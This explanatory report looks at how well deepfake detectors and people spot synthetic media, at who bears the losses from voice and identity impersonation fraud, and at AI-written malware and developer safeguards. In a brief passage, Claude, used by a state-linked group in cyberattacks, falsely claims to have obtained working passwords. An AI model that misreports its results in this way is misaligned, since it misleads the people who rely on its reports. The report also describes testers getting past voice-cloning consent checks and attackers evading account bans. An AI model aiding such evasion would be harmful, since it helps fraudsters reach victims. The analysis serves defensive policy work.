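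Errors on genuine pictures can do more damage. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, of five tools on 15 authentic photos of the Iran war. Ten of the 75 verdicts were wrong, and one tool called six of the photos fake. When Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video from a café to disprove rumors of his death, people shared a detector's verdict that it was 96.9% likely to be AI. The video was real, but someone had apparently blurred the background a little.

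### How well people do

How well people spot fakes depends heavily on which fakes they see. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people judging difficult pictures were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people were right about 85% of the time. The best AI models now score higher, though the people had a better sense of when they might be wrong. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people were right 69% of the time for everyday scenes and 60% for more unusual ones, where they recognized only 40% of the AI images.

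Cloned voices are the bigger worry for phone fraud. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played clips to about 300 people, who correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. A separate group heard pairs of clips and judged a clone and the voice it copied to be the same person about 80% of the time. Both groups were listening carefully to a few seconds of strangers' voices, and a worried employee who thinks the boss is calling is probably easier to fool.

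Training helps somewhat. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a randomized experiment with US intelligence analysts, found that a 30-minute lesson improved their judgment of images. But a lesson built on 50 AI images from 2024 will become outdated, as a detector does.

### When nearly everything is genuine

Even a good detector can be useless if fakes are rare. Suppose a phone company uses one that catches 95% of fake calls and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, and that 1 call in 1,000 is fake. Out of 100,000 calls, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine calls. Fewer than 2% of its 5,090 alarms would be correct.

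In general, if b is the base rate, r the share of fakes the detector catches and f the share of genuine items it flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

A bank's fraud desk might see a much higher share of fakes, because other checks have already sent it the suspicious calls. If 1 in 20 of those calls is fake, about half of the calls that the same detector flags will be fake. If it were used on email, about 45% of which is spam according to Kaspersky, 94% of the messages it flagged would be spam.

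| Per 100,000 calls or messages | Fakes or spam | Caught | Genuine ones flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phone calls | 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Bank fraud desk | 5,000 | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| Email | 45,000 | 42,750 | 2,750 | 94% |

If checking an alarm takes five minutes, the phone company spends about four and a half hours for every fake it catches, and the fraud desk spends ten minutes. Five minutes is a guess, but the ratio between the two times doesn't depend on it. For half of its alarms to be real, the phone company would need a detector that flags about 1 genuine call in 1,000 instead of 1 in 20.

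Current detectors fall far short of that on difficult material. If 1 image in 1,000 were fake and Gemini 3.8 Flash made errors at the rates Yu and colleagues found in their test, fewer than 4% of the images it flagged would be fake.

### What spam filters had going for them

Four conditions helped spam filters, and few of them hold for synthetic media:

| Condition | Social platforms | Newsrooms | Banks | Courts |
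|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users supply correct examples | Rarely | A few, after reporting | Often, once the money is missing | Rarely |
| Bulk sending leaves patterns | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
| Mistakes are cheap | Only if nobody sees a verdict | No | If they only lead to a call back | No |
| Whoever runs the filter gains | Unclear | Yes | If the bank bears the loss | Yes, but one side may not |

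People who click "report spam" are almost always right, because spam is mail they didn't want, but people who report a video as AI are guessing. Lin and colleagues point out that users and platforms usually lack the reliable answers needed to adjust a detector, and that the mix of fakes keeps changing. Chandra and colleagues needed a team of seven to label their collection, and the labelers still disagreed on 7–9% of the items they double-checked. Banks get better feedback because customers who lose money usually complain, but a complaint may not establish whether the voice on the phone was a clone.

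Spammers also had to send huge numbers of messages, about 12 million for each sale in the Storm experiment, which gave filters many examples to learn from. A scammer impersonating a chief executive needs to fool only one employee. Some people post AI videos in bulk, and a platform that has identified a fake can look for copies of it. But a faked document or recording in a lawsuit may appear only once.

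A spam filter's mistakes usually do little harm because a misplaced message sits in the junk folder, where its owner can find it. A bank can similarly check a suspicious call by calling the customer back on a known number. A platform could quietly show a suspicious post to fewer people, although this might do serious harm if the post is a genuine photograph from a war zone. A newspaper that calls a real atrocity photo fake harms its own reputation and the victims, and a judge who makes the same mistake may decide the case wrongly. In court, a litigant who offers fake evidence has every reason to dispute an accurate detector, and one facing genuine evidence might cite an inaccurate detector to attack it.

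Unlike a perfect spam filter, which would remove what people don't want, a perfect AI detector would flag harmless cartoons, advertisements and touched-up holiday photos along with the frauds. In Blachez and colleagues' audit, detectors classified between 27% and 93% of lightly retouched news photos as AI, depending on the tool. These tools may all have been working as designed, since their makers disagree about how much editing should count.

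### Who buys detectors, and who could switch them on

The New York Times found that banks and insurance companies were adopting detectors to catch fraud, teachers to catch plagiarism, and amateur investigators to check viral posts. Banks and insurers can lose money directly when a fake succeeds, so their use of detectors fits the view that defenses spread when they protect whoever pays for them. Some vendors concentrate on faces because banks and insurers want to verify identities, which may be why these vendors' tools did poorly on a fake picture of a port.

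Most people get their spam filter from their mailbox provider rather than buying one. A handful of social platforms have similar reach, and YouTube already labels some AI videos automatically. But a mailbox provider with a bad filter loses customers, while a fake video that people enjoy can earn a platform as much advertising money as a real one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether synthetic media costs platforms more than it brings in, and the companies seem to disagree. In autumn 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-made videos, while Pinterest let people ask for fewer AI images.

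The big companies offer the public some free checks. According to EBU Spotlight, a site run by Europe's public broadcasters, anyone can upload a picture to Google's Gemini and ask whether AI made it, but the answer depends largely on watermarks and signed records. These checks avoid most false alarms but miss fakes from tools that add neither.

Young and colleagues advise against giving everyone a detector that works from the pixels, because attackers could test their fakes against it, as they could with a public watermark detector. They suggest limiting access to trusted partners, capping the number of queries and withholding the scores. They also worry that people will trust a better detector more, so its remaining mistakes will do more harm.

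Spammers can test their messages too, by opening a Gmail account. Mailbox providers can tolerate this because a spammer who finds wording that works still has to send it to many people, and recipients' reports soon train the filter to catch it. Someone with one forged recording needs to get past a detector only once. A platform could still run a detector by default without publishing its results, as mailbox providers do, and attackers would learn much less from each attempt.

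### Looking at accounts instead of pixels

Many of the bad results may come from old training data, which companies can replace. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the open detectors on part of their collection, the best audio detector's AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.92. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) then raised a simple open method's accuracy on the collection's images from 63% to 81%, nearly matching the best commercial product. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system built for regular updating, much as mail providers keep updating their filters. Retraining and updating still require someone to find and label new fakes, which is slow and costly without a reliable "report" button.

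General-purpose models may improve without that work. Yu and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and set it to low for three other models, including Gemini, so their results may understate what these models can do. The models can also use facts about the world, and one rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had information that the sign had survived. But when Yu and colleagues cropped away captions and other surrounding material, the share of fakes that GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 62% to 34%, so it was relying heavily on clues that a careful forger would leave out.

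The optimists' best argument is that defenders don't have to rely on the picture. Spam blocklists filtered email by sender, regardless of the message. A platform can see that an account is a day old, or that fifty accounts posted the same clip within a minute. Meta has for years removed networks of fake accounts because of how they behave, whatever they post. Evidence of this kind stays useful when a company releases a new image generator.

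Checking only posts from suspicious accounts also helps when fakes are rare. Suppose 1 post in 1,000 is a deceptive fake, but among posts from accounts that behave suspiciously, the share is 1 in 20. If a platform runs the 95% detector only on the suspicious group, about half of its alarms are real, as at the fraud desk, instead of fewer than 2%. But it misses every fake from an account that looks normal, including those that ordinary people share because they believe them.

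When a scammer fakes a call from the chief executive, the payment may reveal the fraud. A transfer to an account the company has never paid before is suspicious however convincing the voice was, and the bank can see the transfer without listening to the call.

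## Who has reason to pay for stopping impersonation?

The spread of defenses against impersonation may depend less on the technology than on who loses the money. A bank may notice that a company is about to send $200,000 to an account it has never paid before. The bank could hold the payment and call the company to check, but most such payments are legitimate, and customers dislike delays. If the customer bears the whole loss from a fraud, the bank has little reason to risk annoying them. Britain has been testing the effect of moving losses to payment firms since October 2024, when it began requiring them to refund many scam victims.

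### What authentication can't prove

Some impersonators forge the origin of a call or email, so that the victim's phone shows the bank's real number or the email carries the chief executive's real address. Others clone a voice or face. Others open an account that seems to belong to someone else, such as a messaging profile with the boss's name and photo. A single scam can combine all three methods.

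Authentication works only against forged domains and phone numbers. A scammer with a lookalike domain and a rented phone number passes both DMARC and STIR/SHAKEN, because these checks verify the domain or number, not the person using it.

Voices and faces have no equivalent of domain certificates. A domain has one owner, who can prove control of it, but no registry assigns voices, and anyone with a recording can copy one.

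The closest example is bank software that compares a caller's voice with an earlier recording of the customer. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, calls the software an effective tool. Fraud through telephone banking fell 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record, though partly because fewer people now bank by phone. Voice cloning evidently hasn't made the method useless yet. The software protects the bank from fake customers, but customers can't check a caller who claims to be from the bank in the same way, because they have no recordings of its staff.

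### How much of the loss involves AI

Americans reported impostors more than a million times in 2025 and said they had lost $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before, according to the FTC (2026). Reports of people posing as government officials rose 40%, partly because of texts demanding unpaid road tolls, which don't require voice cloning. The FTC puts losses at about $920 million to fake officials and nearly $1 billion to fake businesses, especially fake banks.

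The FBI collects its own complaints, and for 2025 it counted those that mentioned AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these losses for the scams that most often involve posing as someone:

| Type of scam | Reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentioned AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
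| Romance, and relatives in distress | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Calls that imitate a relative in trouble, the best-known use of voice cloning, account for just over $5 million of the AI-linked losses. Most of the losses came from investment scams, in which criminals use chatbots to keep thousands of conversations going and make fake videos of celebrities recommending a scheme.

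The FBI thinks many victims don't realize that AI was involved. As proof, it cites the gap between the $632 million in investment losses linked to AI and the total of more than $8 billion, but the gap would look the same if most of those scams hadn't used AI. An alleged New York scheme to mimic chief executives is a better sign of undercounting. Prosecutors say it took more than $100 million, over three times the FBI's AI-linked total for business email compromise, although its victims were in many countries and some of the thefts may not have happened in 2025.

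Businesses that mentioned AI in an email compromise complaint lost about $224,000 on average, compared with $123,000 for all such complaints. AI may help criminals steal larger sums, or businesses that lose more may investigate more carefully and notice the use of AI. Only 135 complaints mentioned AI, so a few large thefts could also explain the difference.

### Checks that don't depend on the voice

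An old defense against a false caller is to hang up and dial a number already known to be real. This works against a forged number, a cloned voice or a fake account, because the victim chooses the channel. It takes a few minutes and needs nobody else's cooperation. But employees may not be willing to keep a seemingly impatient boss waiting, so a company does better to require a call back for every new payee than to let each employee decide. Good measurements of how well this works are scarce, because companies don't report the frauds that a phone call prevented.

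Banks can also slow the payment down. Since late 2024, British firms have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have good grounds to suspect fraud. Time matters because stolen money moves on quickly. When British firms refund a scam victim, they recover only 16% of the money from the accounts that received it, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). (APP, or authorised push payment, is the British term for a payment that a victim makes because of a scammer's lies.)

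One British scheme trains bank branch staff to recognize customers who may be acting on a scammer's instructions and to call the police. UK Finance says that in 2025 the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests and saved customers £58.8 million, or about £4,900 a call. In one case, two customers had already paid roofers £16,000 and returned to withdraw another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside. But few people now pay scammers at a branch. Branches handled about 1% of scam payments in 2025, accounting for 6% of the money.

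Banks can't see customers who use an app, so they have to look for other signs of a scam. Mobile networks now send some British banks live signals about a customer's calls, which can show that the customer is on the phone while moving their savings. Name checks, which compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, have covered about 90% of transfers between British banks since the largest banking groups introduced them from 2020.

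Phone makers and phone companies are trying defenses too. Google offers a feature on some Pixel phones that analyzes a call on the device and warns the user if it resembles a scam, such as a supposed bank employee asking for a transfer to a "safe account." The warning depends on what the caller asks for, so the quality of a voice clone makes no difference. Some American carriers display a company's name and logo on incoming calls after verifying its identity. Businesses pay for this because people answer such calls more often, which is a more reliable motive than public spirit. But a missing logo, like a missing signature on a photo, is still weak evidence of fakery.

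Some platforms search for famous people's faces. Meta compares faces in suspicious advertisements with the profile pictures of public figures and blocks the ad if the faces match and it finds that the ad is a scam. YouTube lets creators register their face, then shows them videos that seem to contain an AI copy of it so they can ask for removal. Both companies have a reason to keep well-known people happy. Neither tool helps with phone calls, and neither would protect an accountant from someone impersonating a boss who isn't famous.

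### What changed when payment firms had to pay

Before October 2024, British banks refunded scam victims under a voluntary code, which they had drawn up with consumer groups after a formal complaint to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). By 2022 the code covered about 90% of the relevant transactions. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost. Other firms, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee, refunded 17%.

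The PSR's rule made refunds compulsory for people, charities and the smallest businesses. If a woman in Leeds gets a call from a fake bank employee and sends £5,000 to a criminal's account at another firm, her bank must normally refund her within five working days, though it may deduct up to £100. It can then recover half the refund from that firm. The limit is £85,000 a claim. Payments abroad, transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges and claims from people who were grossly careless don't qualify.

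Frontier Economics, a consultancy that the PSR hired to evaluate the rule, compared scams in the rule's first year with those in 2023. After adjusting for seasonal variation, it found that losses on ordinary bank transfers within Britain were about 21% lower, or £73 million a year. Losses for every £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. Firms spent an extra £31–42 million a year on preventing fraud, by their own estimates, and about £13–14 million on administration. Total refunds stayed about the same because firms refunded a larger share of the smaller losses.

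The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, but differences between firms provide a better test. Firms that received stolen money had generally refunded nothing before, so the rule gave every firm a new reason to look for criminals among its own account holders. Among firms that sent the money, code members already paid most refunds, so the rule changed much more for non-members. If liability drives prevention, the biggest changes should have come on the receiving side and among firms outside the code.

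The five firms that received scam money at the highest rates cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. Code members mostly described refining existing systems, and firms outside the code were more likely to describe new ones. At one firm outside the code, the chief executive led a review that produced new fraud-detection models, holds on risky payments and closer checks on incoming money. The firm called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment."

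Some of this pattern would have appeared anyway. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to do better in the next, and those with weak controls had more room to catch up. Still, falls of more than half at all five of the worst firms are hard to attribute to luck, and firms usually prefer to credit themselves rather than a regulator. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The PSR's summary attributes the whole £73 million to its policy, which the evaluation doesn't support.

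Criminals also moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on scam payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, Frontier Economics calculates that it prevented £52 million a year in losses (£73 million, plus £18 million for scams that victims haven't yet reported, minus £39 million). Firms' extra costs were £44–56 million, so the net result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The evaluators think the true figure is better, because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

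Many bankers had feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The PSR (2026) reports that in the first 18 months firms returned £316 million, 88% of the money lost to scams that qualified, and rejected only 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. The 3% figure is weak evidence that customers stayed careful, since firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care is hard to apply. Stronger evidence comes from a January 2025 survey in which only 24% of people knew the policy existed, since the rest can't have grown careless because of a guarantee they hadn't heard of. If awareness rises, customers could still become less careful.

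### Where victims bear the loss

In the United States, banks generally have to refund a transfer that a thief makes without the customer's permission, but not one that a scammer tricks the customer into making. Anderson and Moore wrote that American banks had better incentives than British banks on disputed card and cash machine transactions. For scams, British banks now have the better incentives.

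Losses by people and companies in Britain to scammers posing as police, bank staff, chief executives or other organizations fell by about a third, from £151.5 million in 2020 to £98 million in 2025, according to UK Finance. Over the same years, reported losses to impostors in the United States nearly tripled, according to the FTC. The American category also includes romance scams, but adding those to the British total still leaves a fall of 19%. The comparison is rough because the American figures cover losses that victims report to the government, while the British figures cover losses that banks confirm.

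The refund rule can't explain most of the British decline. Losses to people posing as police or bank staff peaked at £137.3 million in 2021, had already halved to £67.9 million by 2024, and fell to £55.5 million in 2025. UK Finance credits public education and warnings in banking apps. The voluntary code and the name checks were also in force, so the decline was partly due to banks accepting liability before any rule required it, under pressure from a regulator that could impose one.

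UK Finance reported that total losses to authorised payment scams in Britain rose 19% in 2025. This does not necessarily contradict the evaluation, because UK Finance counts scams differently. It records a scam when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so many of the 2025 cases probably began before the rule. It also includes payments abroad, which the rule does not cover.

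American policy relies more on pursuing the scammers. In 2024 the FTC finalized a rule that lets it sue people who impersonate businesses or government agencies and recover money for victims. The agency has since brought a dozen cases and obtained more than $70 million, about 2% of what Americans reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone.

### The companies that clone voices

A company that sells voice cloning does not bear the loss when a customer uses its product to defraud someone. In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025), Consumer Reports examined what such companies did about consent when no general rule required them to do anything. Its testers cloned a colleague's voice from existing audio with all six products.

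| Company | Check on consent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | Tick a box | The testers ticked it |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice live | They played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | Read out a consent statement | They could fake it with another company's clone |

Descript's check was the best of the six. NBC Miami describes it as difficult to falsify except by cloning the voice elsewhere, while IT Brew (2025) reports that Consumer Reports thought it easy to get around. Both can be right, because cloning a voice elsewhere was easy. A criminal could clone the voice at a company that only required ticking a box, have the clone read Descript's statement, and upload the recording. A careful company's check was therefore only as strong as its most careless rival's, and it still inconvenienced honest customers.

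Some companies have done more without a law requiring it. OpenAI demonstrated a voice-cloning tool in March 2024 but held off on a general release because of the risk of misuse. ElevenLabs blocks clones of some politicians' voices. These steps are consistent with a fear of scandal, since faking a president's voice causes a much bigger scandal than faking a grandson's. The companies may also have improved their checks since the test, which was more than a year and a half ago.

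### Can the market manage it?

The best evidence for leaving impersonation to the market comes from companies that bear their own losses. The refund rule excludes all but the smallest businesses, and British victims of fake chief executives got back only 20% of their money in 2025, compared with 80% for victims of fake police and bank staff. Losses to fake chief executives fell 53% that year, to £5.6 million in 197 cases. Across all authorised payment scams, business accounts lost 11% less and personal accounts 26% more. With so few cases, one or two big thefts could change the 53% figure a lot, and late-reported investment scams inflate the 26% figure. But companies seem to protect themselves when the money is theirs, and a rule that staff call back to confirm payment requests costs little.

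TSB's refund guarantee also shows that a bank can choose to cover its customers' scam losses and advertise that it does. If customers moved to banks that protected them, other banks would follow. The PSR tried to encourage this by publishing how much money each large bank's customers lost to scams and how much the bank refunded. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that banks with poor results lost more customers because of them. People rarely consider the risk of being scammed when they choose a bank, so competition gave banks only a weak incentive to protect them.

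The firms that held the criminals' accounts had no such reason to pay, since the victims weren't their customers. Before the rule, the worst of these firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their payments, as the best. This is an ordinary spillover, and making the receiving firm pay half directly remedies it. Data sharing has a tipping point of the sort Ozment and Schechter described. Firms told Frontier Economics that it becomes valuable only once most of them take part, that small firms doubt it is worth the cost, and that efforts to make it compulsory have stalled.

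Banks want other industries to be liable for scam losses too. UK Finance reports that 66% of scam cases start online and account for 32% of losses, while 17% start by phone or text and account for 28%, yet only payment firms have to refund victims. UK Finance represents the banks, so it has an interest in this argument, but it cites a useful experiment in which one large platform caught 30% more fraudulent advertisements when banks shared what they knew. A platform that had to cover part of the losses would have had more reason to ask for that information earlier. Singapore has already made phone companies liable for some phishing losses if they neglect their duties, and Australia has passed a law that puts duties on platforms and phone companies as well as banks.

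Liability has drawbacks that the totals don't show. At most British firms for which Frontier Economics had figures, refunds fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one they rose by 2.6% of revenue. Firms may respond by turning away customers who look risky, including some honest people with unusual lives. Liability may also make it harder for small firms to enter the market.

Unlike any rule for voice-cloning companies, a refund rule applies however the caller faked the voice. A consent law can't reach a criminal who downloads a free cloning program and runs it at home. A bank that has to refund the victim pays the same whether the caller used a commercial product, a free program or mimicry, so it has a reason to stop the payment without anyone having to prove that AI was involved.

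## Who can block malware written with AI?

Companies that protect computers have a good chance of stopping AI-written malware with tools they already have. Security software can detect a program by what it does, such as stealing passwords, regardless of who wrote it. Similarly, a bank can hold a suspicious payment without knowing how the scammer faked a voice. AI developers could stop some malware earlier by refusing to help write it, but they have weaker reasons to act than security companies do, and they can't refuse requests to a model that someone runs on their own computer.

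### What attackers have done with AI

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI, security products or both. Google sells both, and the summary of its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) warns of the attacks and promotes a Google defense in the same sentence. Google's investigators also publish some of the most detailed public accounts, and much of the activity they describe is ordinary. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers, like other users, mostly used AI to look things up and fix problems. *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by September the group's researchers assumed every attacker was using AI in some way. If they are right, AI will soon be as ordinary a tool for attackers as a search engine, and counting the attacks that involve it will be of little use.

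AI also makes attackers faster. One criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large-scale theft of login details in less than six hours, according to the security news site CyberInsider. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* attributes the current advantage to this kind of efficiency. Such efficiency can let small groups attempt what once took a government's resources, as Townsend (2026) warns in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

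In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described what it believes is the first zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one bypassed the second login step of a popular server management tool, but it worked only for someone who already had a valid password. The criminals planned to use it on many targets at once. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack. Google believes AI was involved because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

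Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations, and that the model did 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Models have improved a lot since then, so those mistakes are probably less of an obstacle now.

Threat reports describe memorable cases, so they can't show how common AI-enabled attacks are. McBroom's count for Palo Alto Networks comes closer to measuring a rate. It found only 12 of 405 samples of AI-enabled malware on customers' machines. But when an AI agent runs an attack from the attacker's side, the victim's computer may contain only ordinary hacking tools. The count would miss the AI's role, although ordinary defenses might still stop the attack.

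The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make break-ins more effective through 2027, mainly by improving methods attackers already used. Most documented cases fit that forecast.

### Why it matters little who wrote the code

The oldest antivirus method compares files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. It is quick and rarely flags a legitimate program, but a signature can stop working when the code it describes changes. AI makes such changes easy. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that malware aimed at Ukrainian organizations contained large amounts of harmless filler code, apparently written by AI to make the programs look legitimate. In one program, the filler included 32 checks of whether daylight saving time was in effect.

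Malware authors used software to rewrite their code decades before chatbots existed. The German laboratory AV-Test has for years recorded several hundred thousand new malicious or unwanted programs a day, so signatures alone were inadequate long before AI made the problem worse.

Behavior-based detection monitors what a program does while it runs. Ransomware, for example, scrambles a victim's files and demands money to restore them. Security software may detect an unfamiliar program opening hundreds of documents within seconds, replacing them with unreadable data and trying to delete the backups. It can then halt the program, often after only a few files are lost. A criminal could ask a chatbot to rewrite the ransomware a thousand times, but every version would still have to scramble the files. This explains McBroom's finding that ordinary detection catches AI-written malware.

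A similar approach works before a program runs. In August 2025 Microsoft blocked a phishing campaign that hid its purpose with code probably written by AI. Microsoft reported that the code didn't conceal other signs, such as how the attackers sent the messages and where the links led.

Behavior-based detection can act only after a program has started, and it can mistake legitimate programs for malware. Backup software, for instance, also opens thousands of files. If the detector often interrupts it, the owner may turn the detector off, as Trammell's argument predicts. Behavior-based detection also does little against an attacker who logs in with a stolen password, since no malicious program has to run. AI-assisted theft of login details may therefore be a bigger problem for defenders than AI-written malware.

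Malware that uses an AI model while running is harder to predict. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined PROMPTSPY, which used a Gemini model to decide which buttons to press on an infected Android phone. Its actions could vary from phone to phone, but it still had to read the screen, press buttons and contact an AI service, all of which security software can watch for. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it, and found no apps containing it in Google Play. Google Play Protect, which is on by default on most Android phones, blocks the known versions. Google could act on both the phone and the model because it runs both Play Protect and Gemini. A company may not have that advantage against malware that uses a rival's model.

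### Who gets protection without asking

Antivirus software reached most people once Microsoft built it into Windows, turned it on by default and updated it automatically. Those conditions still hold for most phones and home computers. Owners also still have a reason to want protection, since ransomware hurts the person whose computer it infects. In that respect, defenses against AI-written malware fit the view that defenses spread when they protect whoever installs them.

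New kinds of software can get the same treatment. After criminals published malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, its makers arranged for the malware-checking site VirusTotal to scan every add-on in their public marketplace. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, which is part of the company that owns VirusTotal, the marketplace now approves each add-on, adds a warning or blocks it, so users don't have to check for themselves. Bucknall and colleagues argue that security gets more expensive to add as a technology spreads, which is a good reason to add these checks early.

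But many devices and organizations are left out:

- Play Protect comes only with Google's own services, which some Android phones, including most of those sold in China, don't have.
- Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when hundreds of millions of people still used it. It said it would keep updating the built-in antivirus, but an antivirus update doesn't fix a flaw in the operating system.
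- Home routers rarely run any security software, and many no longer receive updates. State-backed groups have used AI to look for flaws in routers, and attackers often use hijacked routers to hide where they are.
- Small firms may have software that detects suspicious behavior but nobody to read its warnings at night.

Routers are the worst of these cases, because the owner hardly notices the hijacking and someone else is harmed. Their owners are like Varian's computer owner, who wouldn't pay $20 to protect Microsoft. The National Cyber Security Centre warned of a growing divide between systems that can keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that can't. If most computers have good default protection, attackers will have more reason to look for the ones that don't.

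### The race to install fixes

Defenders also use AI to find software flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Big Sleep, Google's agent for finding flaws, helped identify a flaw that attackers were about to use, and that another agent, CodeMender, writes patches. A June 2026 executive order directed three US agencies to form a voluntary clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

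A fix protects a computer only after someone installs it. Once a software maker publishes a fix, attackers learn that the flaw exists and can target people who haven't installed it. Google saw one North Korean group send an AI model thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Browsers and phones install fixes automatically within days. Hospitals, factories and banks often test a fix first, since it could break something else.

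Faster attacks can change when a company should install a security fix. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 million outage, so installing it immediately costs $1,000 on average. Two weeks of testing would remove that risk, but a break-in through the flaw would cost $5 million. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance of a break-in during those two weeks is below 1 in 5,000. If attackers used to need a month to exploit a new flaw and now need a day, the company should probably install the fix immediately.

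Installing fixes quickly is also risky. The company has almost a 10% chance of at least one outage a year if AI finds enough flaws that it has to install 100 such fixes in that time. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update to the security firm CrowdStrike's behavior-based detection product crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

In November 2026, a string of outages hit organizations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press reported that there was no evidence the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. It also reported that organizations were racing to fix flaws found by AI, and that the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this work. The evidence ties AI to only one of the outages, and only indirectly, but an administrator who reads such news may still delay the next fix.

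### What a model developer can do

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes five kinds of safeguard. Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is in use, they can monitor it and limit who has access. They also test it before release to help decide how strict the other safeguards should be. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly describes layers that include blocking and monitoring.

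Refusals are the most visible safeguard, but a model often can't tell what a person intends, because a programmer fixing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it may ask almost the same question. Developers therefore add misuse classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of abuse in what people ask and what the model answers. If malicious conversations are rare enough, even an accurate classifier will flag more legitimate conversations than malicious ones.

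Reviewing a whole account helps identify attackers, because a month of use usually contains more evidence than one question. But the honest people who get flagged repeatedly will mostly be security professionals, whose daily work resembles an attack, and blocking them would weaken defenses against attacks.

Vetted access is meant to solve this. A developer can verify who a customer is and then let a hospital's security team do things that it refuses to everyone else. The June 2026 order also provides for "trusted partners" who can get early access to powerful models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a proposal to publish the criteria for choosing these partners, because government agencies now choose them internally. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software has a strong claim to early access but may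 not know how to ask for it.

Developers also close the accounts of people they catch. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers respond by opening accounts in bulk, sharing them, and spreading their work across several companies' models. Google suggests that AI companies look for network traffic from the services that make this possible.

Bans still seem to hinder attackers. The National CIO Review reports that underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Few people would pay more for stolen accounts if good ones were easy to open. But growing demand alone could explain the rise, and stolen accounts are attractive anyway because someone else pays the bill.

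Companies also publish what they find. Rivals and security firms learn what to look for from Google's threat reports, which cost Google little because they also serve as advertising. The reports are useful even when Google's own model wasn't involved. Google doesn't believe Gemini helped write the zero-day exploit, so it could not have stopped the work by closing an account. It found the exploit by investigating criminals.

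### Whose customers get hurt

Mailbox providers also have to judge which users are abusing a service, but they have much better reasons to get it right:

| | Mailbox provider | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers when abuse gets through | Its own users | Usually strangers |
| Who reports mistakes | Users, by clicking "report spam" | Hardly anyone, since victims rarely know which model the attacker used |
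| Cost of a false alarm | A message in the junk folder | A refused customer, who may switch to a rival |
| Can the abuser go elsewhere? | No, the spammer has to reach those mailboxes | Yes, to another developer or a downloadable model |

The last row may matter most. Gmail can impose rules on anyone who wants to reach Gmail users, but a malware author doesn't need any particular developer's model. One developer's strict rules mostly just inconvenience criminals, who then try another model. A careful voice-cloning company had the same problem, because criminals could turn to its careless rivals.

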